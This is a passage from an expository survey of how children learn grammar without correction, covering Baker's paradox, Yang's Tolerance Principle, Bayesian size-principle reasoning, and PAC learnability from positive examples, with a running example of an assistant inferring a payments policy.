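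The running total of recasts rose with the children's accuracy, but Morgan and colleagues point out that any total that grows over time would do the same, such as the number of animal crackers a child had eaten. Once they controlled for time, they found no positive correlation, and over periods of weeks, more recasts predicted less grammatical speech.

Recasts seem unlikely to do harm. Parents may simply recast more while a child is struggling with a construction. *Useful Evidence on Negative Evidence* (1996), a reply, tested the statistical method on data from models in which recasts completely determined what a child learned, supplemented other learning, inhibited it or had no effect. The method could not distinguish these cases, so the results from Adam, Eve and Sarah are poor evidence for either side.

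An experimenter can avoid part of this difficulty by controlling what each child hears and when. Matthew Saxton did so in 1997 to test his *contrast theory*, which holds that a correct form is especially informative straight after the child's error. A child who says "goed" and immediately hears "went" can notice that the adult has expressed the same meaning differently. Hearing "went" an hour later gives the child the same positive example without the contrast. Saxton worked with 36 children, aged five on average, and six new irregular past tense forms. The children used the correct form more often, and persisted with fewer errors, when an adult supplied it in reply to an error than when they heard it as an ordinary example.

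So children can use such replies, at least in the short run. But an adult who says "went" has only produced a correct form. To conclude that "goed" is wrong, the child must assume that English doesn't allow both. The same assumption would wrongly rule out "He turned the light on" for a child who had heard "He turned on the light".

In 2003 Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reported that adults often supply contrasts of this kind in ordinary conversation. They studied five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's errors more often than they repeated error-free sentences. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax at similar rates, which partly answers Marcus, although they reformulated less as the children grew older. The children sometimes repeated the corrected words or acknowledged them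 with a "yeah", and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

Children were evidently listening, but they could pick up a correct form without giving up the wrong one. Morgan and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Michael Farrar in which 23-month-olds were two to three times as likely to imitate a grammatical element, such as a word ending, when it came in a corrective recast as when it came in another reply. The same children were also three times as likely to repeat their original error after recasts.

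Word meanings may be easier to correct than grammar, because parents do object to false statements. Alex's mother told him that something was not orange, though she taught him nothing about syntax. De Carvalho and Dautriche (2025), in *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings*, found that children can learn from negative evidence about words before they are two.

### Several weak pressures at once

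MacWhinney (1993), in *The (il)Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, agrees with Marcus that a child who treated parents' replies as a simple signal of right or wrong would need immense amounts of data. He thinks parents mainly try to understand the child and keep the conversation going. If they marked every error, they would object to nearly all of the child's first thousand utterances, and the child might learn only to avoid talking to them.

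On his account, a parent's reply helps because it contains the correct form, which competes with the child's error. The child forms "goed" by analogy with verbs like "kicked", but remembers "went" from hearing it. Each further "went" strengthens that memory, until the child says "went" almost every time, without anyone having to explain that "goed" is wrong. This also explains why the error can appear after the child has already said "went" correctly, since the analogy has grown strong while the memory is still fairly weak.

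MacWhinney's 2004 paper adds other processes. Children often begin by using words only in the ways they have heard. They may also use indirect negative evidence, monitor their own speech, or find new cues to where a pattern applies. MacWhinney proposes that these processes support one another, so that a child can recover from an error even when one of them fails. He doesn't claim that any of them is sufficient alone.

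In *Item-based Constructions and the Logical Problem*, MacWhinney also uses children's errors to argue against the nativists. Some linguists hold that inborn constraints stop children from ever making certain mistakes, such as moving a noun out of the phrase it belongs to. But a boy called Seth, between the ages of three and five, asked "What am I cooking on a hot?", where the missing word was "stove". He accepts that such errors are rare, but argues that if children make them at all, anyone who believes in the constraint must also explain how they recover.

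Critics can reply that a list of helpful processes is not a complete model of a learner. Scholz objected that caution alone does not overcome Gold's theorem, and MacWhinney cites work showing that a rule of one form per meaning does not overcome it either. MacWhinney's account still relies on the kind of internal mechanism that Marcus thought children must have, since competition between a remembered form and an invented one is such a mechanism. But it suggests that the mechanism could be ordinary memory and analogy, with no inborn knowledge of grammar.

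Competition also works best when the child often hears a correct form that means exactly the same as the error, as "went" does for "goed". Adults say "went" many times a day, but a child who says "Don't giggle me" may wait a long time to hear anyone say "Don't make me giggle".

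## Baker's paradox and the first solutions, 1979 to 2016

Most researchers who looked for parental corrections recorded mothers with two-year-olds. Watkins (1987), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, points out that the errors that most puzzled theorists involve constructions children learn later. One is the double object dative, the subject of C. L. Baker's 1979 paradox. Baker asked how children find out that they can say "give the museum money" but not "donate the museum money".

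Three claims about this case look plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- The rule is productive, meaning that speakers apply it to verbs they have never heard in the double object pattern. When "text" became a verb, people could immediately say "text Bill the news".
- The exceptions are arbitrary. Nothing that a child could observe about "donate" marks it as different from verbs that allow both patterns.
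- Children get no negative evidence.

If all three were true, a child who had learned the rule from "give", "send" and "show" would apply it to "donate" too, since nothing about the verb would exclude it. Without negative evidence to correct the mistake, the child would grow up saying "donate the museum money", which most adults don't say. So at least one of the claims must be false, or true only for part of childhood. The psychologists who studied parents' replies questioned the claim about negative evidence, while Baker questioned the rule.

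### Learning verb by verb

Baker proposed that children learn which patterns each verb takes by hearing it used, never form the rule, and use "donate" only as adults do. Linguists call this *lexical conservatism*. It is the strategy of starting narrow, applied to one verb at a time.

Children also make mistakes such as "goed" and "foots", which Baker called benign because the child will eventually hear "went" and "feet" in their place. He called errors like "donate the museum money" embarrassing, because they have no such exact counterpart. As Watkins describes the proposal, children have an inborn constraint against any rule whose mistakes positive examples could not later correct. They should therefore make benign errors but not embarrassing ones.

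Children do overgeneralize the double object pattern. The psychologist Melissa Bowerman recorded her own daughters saying "Don't say me that, or you'll make me cry" at two and a half, "I said her no" at three, and "Choose me the ones that I can have" after the age of five. In 1989 Jess Gropen, Steven Pinker and colleagues reported what they found when they searched transcripts of several children. According to the totals Yang (2016) gives in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, 5% of the children's double object sentences were overgeneralizations, involving 14% of the verbs they used in the pattern. Children make errors like "goed" at about the same rate, and few people doubt that they have a rule for the past tense.

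Experiments with invented verbs also count against Baker. Conwell and Demuth showed three-year-olds a new action, in which an object travelled to someone by conveyor belt or catapult, and described it with a verb such as "pilk". Some children heard only "I pilked the cup to Petey" and others only "I pilked Petey the cup". Children in both groups could produce the pattern they had not heard.

Baker may still be partly right about how children begin. *The acquisition of English dative constructions*, a study of seven children between eighteen months and five years old, found that most of them used the double object dative before the prepositional one. It attributed this to how often they had heard particular verbs in each pattern. A child could learn the first few verbs separately and form the rule later, but would still have to learn somehow that the rule excludes "donate".

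### Are the exceptions really arbitrary?

Pinker argued in 1989 that the exceptions follow from the meanings of verbs. His *broad-range rule* is that the double object pattern describes causing someone to have something. You can send a package to a boarder or to the border, and you can "send the boarder a package", but you can't "send the border a package", because a border cannot own one.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Whispering a secret to someone also causes them to have it, but "whisper him the secret" is ungrammatical. Pinker therefore divided the verbs into narrower classes. Verbs for instantly setting something in motion, such as "throw" and "toss", allow the double object. So do verbs for committing to give something later, such as "promise", and verbs for instruments of communication, such as "telegraph" and "email". Verbs for a manner of speaking, such as "whisper"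 and "shout", do not.

A child who hears "throw him the ball" can extend the pattern to "toss", which belongs to the same narrow class, but not to "whisper". Hearing "tell him the secret" does not justify extending it to "whisper" either, because "tell" specifies the kind of message and "whisper" specifies the manner of speaking. The child again starts narrow, but with small classes of verbs instead of single verbs.

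Pinker also proposed a condition on sound. Verbs that allow the double object tend to have one syllable or stress on the first, as words of Germanic origin usually do, while verbs from Latin tend to resist it. Children can hear how long a word is without knowing its etymology. Gropen and colleagues taught seven-year-olds invented verbs and found that they extended short ones like "moop" and "keat" to the other pattern 54.7% of the time, against 39.1% for long ones like "orgulate" and "calimode". The children were evidently sensitive to the difference but treated it as a tendency, since they still often extended the long verbs.

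Neither condition separates the verbs cleanly. Bowerman pointed out that "radio" and "xerox" take the double object although Pinker's early criteria exclude them, and that "choose" satisfies the criteria but does not take it. "Assign", "guarantee" and "promise" come from Latin but allow the pattern. "Donate" is close in meaning to "offer" and "promise", and many Americans stress its first syllable, so a child following Pinker's conditions could easily put it in a class that allows the double object. Yang objects that defining a still narrower class to exclude it only restates the facts the child has to learn.

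The classes also differ between languages. Verbs like "throw" take a double object in English, Greek and Hebrew but not in Icelandic or Mandarin. Children must therefore learn which classes allow the pattern in their own language, and it seems unlikely that a class for verbs like "telegraph" and "email" is innate.

Children's errors are also difficult for Pinker to explain. He suggested that a child who says "Jay said me no" has confused "say" with "tell". This is possible for a two-year-old, but some recorded errors come from children aged five to seven, who have heard both verbs thousands of times. An earlier version of his theory did include a way for children to recover from such errors. As Watkins describes it, a child gives up an invented form after hearing a competing form with the same function. This works well for "goed", but for "donate the museum money" the child must first decide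 that "donate money to the museum" is a competitor and not just another option, as the same form is with "give".

### How many exceptions can a rule have?

Yang answers that the rule can be productive for a young child and stop being productive later. Under his *Tolerance Principle*, a rule that could apply to N words is productive only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. A word such as "give" counts once, however often the child hears it.

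Yang derives the formula from the time that a speaker needs to find the right form of a word. Suppose that speakers keep the exceptions to a rule in a list, the most frequent first, and check the whole list before they apply the rule. With e exceptions, every regular word then costs e steps. Without a rule, speakers must list all N words, and the word in position r costs r steps. Yang assumes Zipf's law, by which the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the most frequent, the third a third as often, and so on. The average cost of the full list is then about N/ln N steps. The average cost with the rule is about

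(e/N) × (e/ln e) + (1 − e/N) × e,

where the first term covers the exceptions and the second the regular words. For 100 words, the full list costs about 22 steps on average. A rule with 10 exceptions costs about 9 steps, so it saves time, while a rule with 40 exceptions costs about 28 and is slower than having no rule. Yang puts the break-even point at roughly N/ln N exceptions.

Gropen and colleagues list 107 verbs that allow the prepositional dative, of which 73 also allow the double object and 34 do not. The limit on exceptions for 107 verbs is 107/ln 107, or about 23, so an adult who knows all these verbs cannot have a productive rule that turns any prepositional dative into a double object one.

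A small child knows fewer verbs. Yang searched five million words of speech to children, roughly a year's worth, for verbs that describe causing someone to have something. He found 49, of which 38 appeared in the double object pattern and 11 did not. Those 11 exceptions are below the limit of 49/ln 49, or 12.6, so the rule is productive. One of the 11 is "say", and a child with this rule will sometimes produce "Jay said me no", as real children do.

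For older speakers, Yang ranked 92 such verbs by how often they occur in spoken American English:

| Most frequent verbs known | Allow the double object | Do not | Limit (N/ln N) | Is the rule productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 4.3 | yes |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 6.7 | yes |
| 30 | 26 | 4 | 8.8 | yes |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 10.8 | yes |
| 50 | 34 | 16 | 12.8 | no |
| 70 | 43 | 27 | 16.5 | no |
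| 92 | 52 | 40 | 20.3 | no |

The rule fails once the vocabulary reaches between 40 and 50 verbs, because the limit on exceptions rises more slowly than the vocabulary, and the rarer verbs, many of them from Latin, are more often exceptions. Children mostly meet these rarer verbs at school, so Yang concludes that Baker's paradox does not arise for a three-year-old. *Learning datives*, which Yang wrote with Silvina Montrul in 2017, applies the same analysis to bilingual learners.

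These numbers are less secure than they look. With two more exceptions among the 49 early verbs, the child would never have formed the rule. The 92 verbs are an estimate, because no suitable recordings cover what children hear into their school years. Yang took published lists of 253 verbs and kept those at least as frequent as "hoist", the rarest dative verb in his sample of speech to children. Some of the speakers he consulted accepted "explain" and "deliver" in the double object pattern, although he thinks such disagreements are too few to change the result.

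### After the rule fails

Yang assumes that learners whose rule has failed divide the words into smaller groups and look for rules within them. Of the 92 verbs, 50 have one syllable, and only 8 of these do not allow the double object. The limit for 50 verbs is 12.8 exceptions, so learners form a productive rule for short verbs, which covers "text". Only 10 of the 42 longer verbs allow the pattern, far too few for a rule, so learners memorize those 10, which do not include "donate".

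On this account, speakers know that "goed" is wrong because they have heard "went", but they avoid "donate the museum money" because they have too little evidence that "donate" allows a double object.

"Say" is harder to explain because it has one syllable, so the rule for short verbs would allow "say me no". Yang excludes it by treating verbs of communication as a separate group. Only 8 of the 19 common ones appear in the double object pattern, and a rule would need 13, so learners should memorize those 8 and eventually stop using "say" this way. But a learner who grouped verbs only by length would keep the error, so the result depends on how the child chooses the groups. Yang therefore faces a version of his own objection to Pinker, although he at least has a numerical test for whether a group supports a rule.

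### Tests and objections

Experiments with small artificial languages support the formula surprisingly well. Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* describes one in which children learned nine new nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four had endings of their own, almost all the children applied the shared ending to further nouns. When only three shared it, none did. In another experiment, 14-month-olds heard 16 items, for which the limit is 5.8. They generalized a word order pattern that had five exceptions, but not one that had six.

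These results support the threshold N/ln N better than they support Yang's explanation for it. Yang admits that N/ln N is a poor approximation for small N, and that an exact calculation for nine nouns would allow only three exceptions. In one version of the noun experiment, the five regular nouns were also the most frequent, so listing all nine would have been faster than using a rule, yet the children used the rule. The experiment with infants presented all the items equally often, so their frequencies did not follow Zipf's law. Yang calls the principle "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective". Children may well have a threshold near N/ln N for some other reason.

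Other critics doubted that people search through words one at a time, since the brain works in parallel. Yang replied that a parallel brain can still recite the digits of pi in order. He also cited data on almost 40,000 words, in which a word's frequency rank predicted reaction time better than its frequency did.

A rule can also be productive when it covers very few words. The German plural ending "-s" applies to about 3% of the common nouns that children hear, but speakers readily add it to new words such as "iPhone". Hans-Olav Enger argued in 2022 that the Tolerance Principle could not allow for this. Yang (2023), in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, replied that learners first find rules for the other endings by grouping nouns by gender and sound, which leaves "-s" as the default for the rest. To show he had not picked convenient groups, he cited a computer program that divides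 words by one feature at a time and found the German rules in nearly the same order as children do.

Goldberg (2018), in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, objects that the principle requires far too many examples. A dative verb counts as an exception if the learner has never heard it in the double object pattern. A learner who knows 100 eligible words must therefore hear at least 78 of them follow a rule before extending it to the rest. The prefix "pre-", as in "pre-Watergate", can attach to almost any noun that suggests a time. Someone who knows 1,000 such nouns would need to hear about 855 of them with "pre-" before inventing another, even if there were no exceptions. Learners would also have to remember every word that had followed the rule, although rules were supposed to save effort. Goldberg thinks that speakers extend patterns to meet their communicative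 needs, unless a conventional alternative such as "youth" preempts a form like "youngness".

Yang called this a perverse reading, because a word enters the count only if the learner has heard it used in a relevant way. A child does not consider the past tense of a verb heard only in the present, and "milk" has no bearing on "pre-". He left "slip" out of his early dative count because adults in the recordings used it for slipping on the ice but never for slipping someone money.

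The reply works well for the past tense, because it is obvious whether a verb has appeared in that tense. It is less convincing for "pre-". If only nouns heard with the prefix count, every noun counted follows the rule and a few examples are enough. If other nouns count too, the learner must judge which of them people could have used with "pre-" but did not. Yang rejects indirect negative evidence because a missing form may not have come up yet, but his own count also depends on deciding when a form had a chance to come up.

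## Learning from what is absent: probability, 1969 to 2010

The strength of Yang's objection to indirect negative evidence depends on how often a missing form would have appeared if the language allowed it. A learner in Gold's model cannot estimate that frequency, but if the examples are drawn at random from the target language, the learner can calculate how surprising a form's absence is.

### Random sentences instead of arbitrary texts

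Two years after Gold's theorem, Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969) replaced the arbitrary text with random sentences from a probabilistic grammar. Such a grammar gives a probability to each choice in building a sentence, and so to every sentence. Horning assumed that the learner starts with a *prior probability* for each candidate grammar and that the sentences are independent draws from the correct grammar. He called the second assumption "the really strong condition".

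The learner multiplies each grammar's prior by the probability that the grammar gives to the sentences so far, and guesses the grammar with the highest product. There are infinitely many candidates, but the learner only has to check a finite number. Once it has found a grammar that fits the sentences, it can ignore every grammar whose prior is below that grammar's product, because multiplying a prior by a probability cannot make it larger. Horning proved that the chance of guessing the best grammar approaches 1 as the sample grows, although misleading samples can still occur. A badly chosen prior only delays the learner, provided that it gives the right grammar a probability above zero.

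One of Horning's examples, small enough to check by hand, uses a sample of ten strings of a's and b's, such as "baba" and "aabb", with 32 letters in all. One grammar allows every string, and a narrower one allows only strings with an even number of a's. All ten strings fit both grammars. The narrow grammar has a longer description, so its prior is 256 times smaller. But the broad grammar has four equally likely options at each step and the narrow one has three, so each letter makes the sample 4/3 times as probable under the narrow grammar. Over 32 letters this comes to a factor of about 10,000, which leaves the narrow grammar about 40 times as probable as the broad one. Horning, who rounded his logarithms, got 44.

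Randomness also makes it possible to fix the learner that guessed N, the set of all positive integers, until 1,000 examples in a row brought nothing new. Suppose that if the target is N, 1 appears with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the largest number so far is m and the target is N, larger numbers should make up 1/2^m of the examples. The learner can therefore wait for m × 2^m examples without a larger number before it switches from N to {1, ..., m}. For m = 10 it waits for 10,240 examples, and if the target is N, the chance that none of them is larger than 10 is about 1 in 22,000. Wrong switches become rare so quickly as m grows that, with probability 1, the learner makes only finitely many. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe a general learner of this kind, which can compute a lower bound on how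 often any given string should occur in any given language.

The waiting times work only because the learner knows the probabilities. If numbers above 10 turned up once in a billion examples, 10,240 examples would be far too few, and under some distributions the learner would keep guessing wrong. Angluin proved in a 1988 technical report that if the examples may come from any distribution, randomness makes no new class of languages learnable, even for a learner that only has to succeed with probability 1. But if the learner can compute good approximations to each candidate's probabilities, it can identify any class that a program can list, including Gold's.

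### The size principle

The simplest assumption about probabilities is that every item in the target is equally likely to appear. Under a hypothesis with k items, each item then has probability 1/k, and n independent examples have probability (1/k)^n if they all belong to the hypothesis and zero otherwise. This gives the *size principle*, which states that among hypotheses that contain all the examples, smaller ones make the examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

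In the payments example, rule A permits 20 kinds of payment and rule C permits 200. Suppose each approved payment is a random draw from the kinds the policy permits. The five approvals then have probability (1/20)^5 under A and (1/200)^5 under C, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the assistant should multiply this ratio by the odds it started with. Even if it first thought C 1,000 times likelier than A, it should now think A 100 times likelier than C.

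The approvals still do not refute C, but if C were the policy, five in a row from the same tenth of the permitted kinds would be very unlikely. The assistant can also favour A because, if that is a mistake, one payment to a new recipient would correct it.

On its own, the principle favours rules that are much too narrow. Suppose that any set of the 200 kinds could be the policy and that all sets have the same prior. The set containing only the five kinds already seen makes the approvals (20/5)^5, or 1,024, times more probable than rule A does, so the assistant would again only memorise. It generalises to the rest of A only if its prior favours A over an arbitrary list of five kinds by more than 1,024 to 1. Horning had the same trade-off in mind when he contrasted grammars that generate exactly the sample with grammars that generate every string. He wanted a measure that would reject both,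 so it had to count the grammar's length as well as its fit to the sample.

With enough examples, a learner can start from almost any prior and still reach the right hypothesis, but children and assistants have to act on finite samples. If C started out ten million times more likely than A, it would still be 100 times more likely after the five approvals.

### Who chose the examples?

The calculation assumed that the policy determined which payments came up. Suppose instead that the payments depend on which bills arrive. Five small bills came in from existing suppliers, and the manager had to pay or refuse each one. The manager would pay all five under either rule A or rule C. The approvals are equally probable under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the assistant has learned nothing about which rule is right.

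Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when the examples are draws from the target itself. In *weak sampling*, something unrelated to the rule selects the items, and the rule only determines their labels. Starting from odds of 1,000 to 1 for C, the same approvals lead to very different conclusions:

| Approvals seen | Strong sampling | Weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for C | 1,000 to 1 for C |
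| 1 | 100 to 1 for C | 1,000 to 1 for C |
| 3 | even | 1,000 to 1 for C |
| 5 | 100 to 1 for A | 1,000 to 1 for C |
| 10 | 10 million to 1 for A | 1,000 to 1 for C |

The approvals alone don't show which column applies. The assistant also has to know how they reached the file. If bills of all 200 kinds arrive equally often and a clerk removes the refused ones, the remaining file is a random sample of permitted payments, and the size principle applies in full. If the clerk leaves the refusals in, the approvals no longer favour A, but the assistant can test A by the share of bills refused, which would be nine in ten under A. The assistant can't tell whether A is right when the file is complete and nobody happened to send an unusual bill.

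Intermediate cases are probably more common than either extreme. Suppose the clerk removes refusals, but 90% of all bills are small ones from existing suppliers. Under A, every approved payment is of this type, and under C 90% of them are. Each approval now favours A by a factor of only 1/0.9, and five approvals by about 1.7. The assistant would need 66 approvals just to make A as probable as C. So the share of a rule's predictions that fail to come true counts against it, rather than its size as such.

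Strong sampling seems the more natural assumption for speech, since adults produce sentences that their grammar allows rather than uttering random strings of words and announcing which ones are grammatical. A teacher might also choose especially informative sentences. But what adults say also depends on what they want to talk about, and a family that never talks about donating will not produce "donate" in any pattern.

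### A limited budget for mistakes

Horning treated sentences as independent draws, although a speaker's next sentence usually relates to the last one. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, drop this assumption. They suppose only that some computer program supplied with random coin flips could have produced the speech the learner hears. Their ideal learner considers every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight, with a program of L bits weighted 2^−L. It then predicts what comes next by combining the weighted predictions of all the programs that fit the speech so far.

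Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the true probabilities, with the speech written as a string of 0s and 1s. At each position, take the squared difference between the learner's probability for the next symbol and the true one. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these errors, over an endless stream of speech, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K.

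The expected error must shrink towards zero because the total is finite. The total is finite because the true program is among those the learner considers, with weight 2^−K, so the learner gives every stretch of speech at least 2^−K times its true probability. However long the speech went on, compressing it with the learner's predictions would take on average at most K bits more than if the true program were known, and every bad prediction adds to this excess.

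Chater and Vitányi apply this to overgeneralization. A learner that puts 10% of its probability on ungrammatical next words has only 90% left for the words that can occur, which wastes at least 0.15 bits per word. If K is a million bits, the learner can waste bits at this rate for about 6.6 million words on average before it reaches the limit. The total probability it assigns to ungrammatical words is therefore finite and proportional to K. It needs no corrections, because its predictions improve a little each time an ungrammatical word it half expected fails to appear.

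It achieves this without becoming too cautious. It never treats a possible continuation as impossible, and the expected number of words whose probability it underestimates a hundredfold is at most about K/5.

This is a good answer to the claim that positive examples could never be enough. Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin argued in a 1999 textbook that children must be born with the constraint that allows "Who do you think will win?" but excludes "Who do you think that will win?", because the constraint only rules sentences out. But a learner that kept expecting the second question would keep making worse predictions than it needed to, and under the theorem this cannot go on forever.

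The result is much weaker as an account of how children learn. K covers everything that affects what people say, including their knowledge of the world, so the limit on total error may be far larger than it would be for learning the grammar alone. The theorem also limits only the total error. A mistake about "donate" adds nothing to that total while nobody says "donate", so a learner could keep it for years. The results about grammaticality assume that the learner hears no ungrammatical sentences.

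No program can carry out the ideal learner's calculation exactly. Chater and Vitányi say they have shown that the information is present in the speech, which leaves open whether a child can extract it. Horning's method was computable but slow even for simple grammars. Up to a few thousand grammars were as simple as the one for strings with an even number of a's, and only about 20 of them fitted the sample. For grammars two or three times as complex, there were millions or billions of alternatives. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) still described working systems as very far from acquiring language by mere exposure, but language models have since made that judgment out of date.

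The choice of programming language acts as a prior, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. The difference is at most a constant, which Chater and Vitányi estimate at hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits for several common types of grammar. A difference of that size is negligible over an endless stream of speech, but it could matter a great deal for a verb that a child hears twenty times.

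### Marbles and verbs

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described bags of marbles, some containing only black marbles and others only white ones. Someone who has noticed this pattern and draws a black marble from a new bag can conclude that the rest are black. If the earlier bags had all been mixed, they could conclude much less from one black marble.

Perfors and colleagues built a model that treats each verb as a bag of marbles and each sentence pattern as a marble colour. It estimates how often each verb appears in each pattern, how common the patterns are overall, and how much verbs differ in the patterns they take. The last estimate determines how much a verb's absence from a pattern should count as evidence that it can't appear there. If most verbs appear in only one pattern, a few uses of a new verb in one pattern are good evidence that it doesn't take the other.

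They first compared the model with adults who had spent five days learning an invented language, in an experiment that Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus published in 2008. The language had eight verbs and two patterns with the same meaning, one seven times as common as the other. One group heard every verb in both patterns, while the other heard seven verbs only in the common pattern and one only in the rare pattern. Both groups then heard new verbs in a single pattern. The first group readily used the new verbs in both patterns, while the second mostly kept to the pattern they had heard. The model did the same. After training on the first group's language, it put a new verb seen only in the rare pattern into the common one nearly 87.5% of the time, as people did.

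For English, Perfors and colleagues counted how often adults used 18 verbs in each dative pattern when talking to Adam, one of the children in Brown and Hanlon's study. They gave the model no information about what the verbs meant. A version that could sort verbs into classes separated those that appeared in both patterns from those that appeared in only one. It also overgeneralized rare verbs more than common ones, and did so less as the data grew. For a verb that had appeared only once, the rate of overgeneralization after the full set of recordings was less than a third of the rate after the first two fifths. Children's errors also decline with age and are less common with frequent verbs.

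Adding clues about meaning reduced the errors further, even when each clue was right only 60% of the time. But the model failed when given thirteen clues, of which six put all the verbs in one class and seven varied at random. This matters for Pinker's verb classes because a child must pick out the relevant parts of a verb's meaning from many irrelevant ones.

The counts from Adam's recordings also show where such a learner will go wrong. "Explain", "mail" and "sell" each occur once, in the prepositional dative. English speakers say "mail her a letter" and "sell her a car", but most reject "explain her the rules". A model with only these counts must treat the three verbs alike. "Tell" occurs 23 times, but only once in the prepositional dative. If that is its true rate, another sample of 23 uses would contain no prepositional "tell" about 36% of the time, and the pattern would look forbidden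 to the learner. Yang makes a similar objection about adjectives. Nobody says "the asleep cat", but children may also never hear many ordinary adjectives before a noun.

More speech would help with "mail" and "tell", but it might not help with "take". Adults used "take" 16 times in the recordings, always in the prepositional dative, and the more such uses the model receives, the more firmly it rejects "take her some soup", which is good English. The model starts with the two patterns marked as alternatives, so it counts every prepositional use as an occasion when the speaker could have chosen the double object. But an adult who says "take the cup to the kitchen" could not have chosen it, because a kitchen cannot own a cup. Such sentences are therefore no evidence against "take her the cup", however many the model receives. Perfors and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how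 a child knows which patterns to compare.

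## How many positive examples are enough? Results from 1984 to 2026

The learners in Gold's and Horning's theorems eventually find the right grammar, but the theorems set no limit on how many examples they need first. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a standard that requires such a limit. In the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, as textbooks now present it, a learner receives a fixed number of random items, each labelled as inside or outside the target, without knowing how often each item occurs. It then makes one guess at the target, which may be wrong about items that rarely come up. If the error limit ε and the failure limit δ are both 5%, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a guess that is wrong about at most 5% of the items it will meet. A class counts as learnable only if, for each ε and δ, a single number of examples is enough for every target in the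 class and every distribution of items.

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's own model differed from the positive-only version of PAC learning. His learner saw only positive examples, could ask whether any particular item belonged to the target, and was never allowed to accept an item outside it. In the positive-only version, the learner can't ask questions, and it may both accept some items outside the target and reject some inside it. In the payments example, the assistant's error rate would cover every bill that arrives, not just the approved ones.

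### Accept only what every rule accepts

The *closure learner* accepts exactly those items that every hypothesis consistent with its examples accepts, a set called the closure of the examples. It therefore never accepts anything outside the target. Its only possible error is to reject items that belong to the target, and the positive examples show how common those items are.

Suppose that a company approves every payment between some minimum and some maximum amount. The closure learner accepts everything from the smallest approved payment it has seen to the largest. To see how many examples it needs, mark off the smallest 2.5% of permitted payments and the largest 2.5%. If the sample includes at least one payment from each end, the learner misses at most 5% of permitted payments, and therefore errs on at most 5% of all bills. The chance that n random approvals all miss the bottom end is 0.975^n,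 which is less than e^(−0.025n), and the same holds for the top. For a general ε, the chance of missing either end is at most 2e^(−εn/2), which is no more than δ once

n ≥ (2/ε) × ln(2/δ).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 40 × ln 40, or about 148 examples, whatever the minimum and maximum are and however the amounts are distributed. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only 212 examples, but reducing the error from 5% to 1% takes 738.

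If the policy also sets a minimum and maximum age for the bill, the permitted payments form a rectangle. The same argument with four edges gives 80 × ln 80, or about 351 examples. Rectangles are an *intersection-closed* class, meaning the overlap of any two rules in the class is also in the class. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that the closure learner achieves the best possible error bound for every such class, up to a constant factor.

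### Why half-planes fail

A half-plane is all the points on one side of a straight line. No learner can learn half-planes from positive examples alone, even though they seem simpler than rectangles. The closure of a set of examples is the smallest convex polygon containing them, because for any point outside that polygon, some half-plane contains all the examples but not that point.

Suppose the permitted payments are 1,000 equally common points on a circle, and the learner sees 100 examples. The polygon around the examples touches the circle only at its corners, so of the 1,000 points, the closure learner accepts only those it has seen and rejects the other 900 or more.

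A bolder learner that accepts the whole circle could be wrong about half the bills. A straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the other 999, so the policy might forbid only that point, and half of all the bills that arrive might fall on it. The approvals would look almost the same as if the policy permitted the whole circle. To do well when the whole circle is permitted, a learner must accept most unseen points, so it will accept the forbidden point in most of these cases and make the same error. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the circle could have more points.

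The general condition uses the *VC dimension*, a measure of how varied the rules in a class are, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of items that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Intervals can do this with two points but not three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Polygons can do it with any number of points on a circle, since the polygon whose corners are the chosen points leaves out all the others.

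A class is learnable from labelled examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. It is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the class of all finite intersections of its rules has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues trace the second result to Mihaly Gereb-Graus's 1989 thesis and note that it has since become a textbook exercise.

| Class of rules | VC dimension | VC dimension of intersections | Learnable from labelled examples | Learnable from positive examples |
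|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Rectangles with level sides | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | infinite | yes | no |
| Permit everything, or all but one of infinitely many items | 1 | infinite | yes | no |
| Convex polygons with any number of sides | infinite | infinite | no | no |

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) show why intersections matter in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*. A polygon with k sides is the intersection of k half-planes, and everything outside it can be divided into k regions, each lying wholly outside one of the half-planes. If all the negative items come from one region, the half-plane that excludes that region is a correct target, so a successful learner of half-planes must reject nearly all of the region. But the positive examples come from inside the polygon whichever region the negatives are in, so the learner's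 guess must reject nearly all of every region at once, which means it has learned the polygon. The number of examples needed to learn a polygon grows without limit as the number of sides increases, even with labels, so no fixed number can be enough for half-planes.

Half-planes become learnable when the learner can ask whether a point is in the target, as in Valiant's original model. Hanneke and colleagues show that the learner can start by drawing the polygon around its examples. At each corner, it extends the two sides that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle that contains all the examples. At least one of these triangles lies entirely inside the target. The learner can check a triangle by asking about its three corners, because a half-plane that contains the corners contains everything between them. Triangles have a small VC dimension, so a moderate number of examples ensures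 that the chosen triangle covers most of the target.

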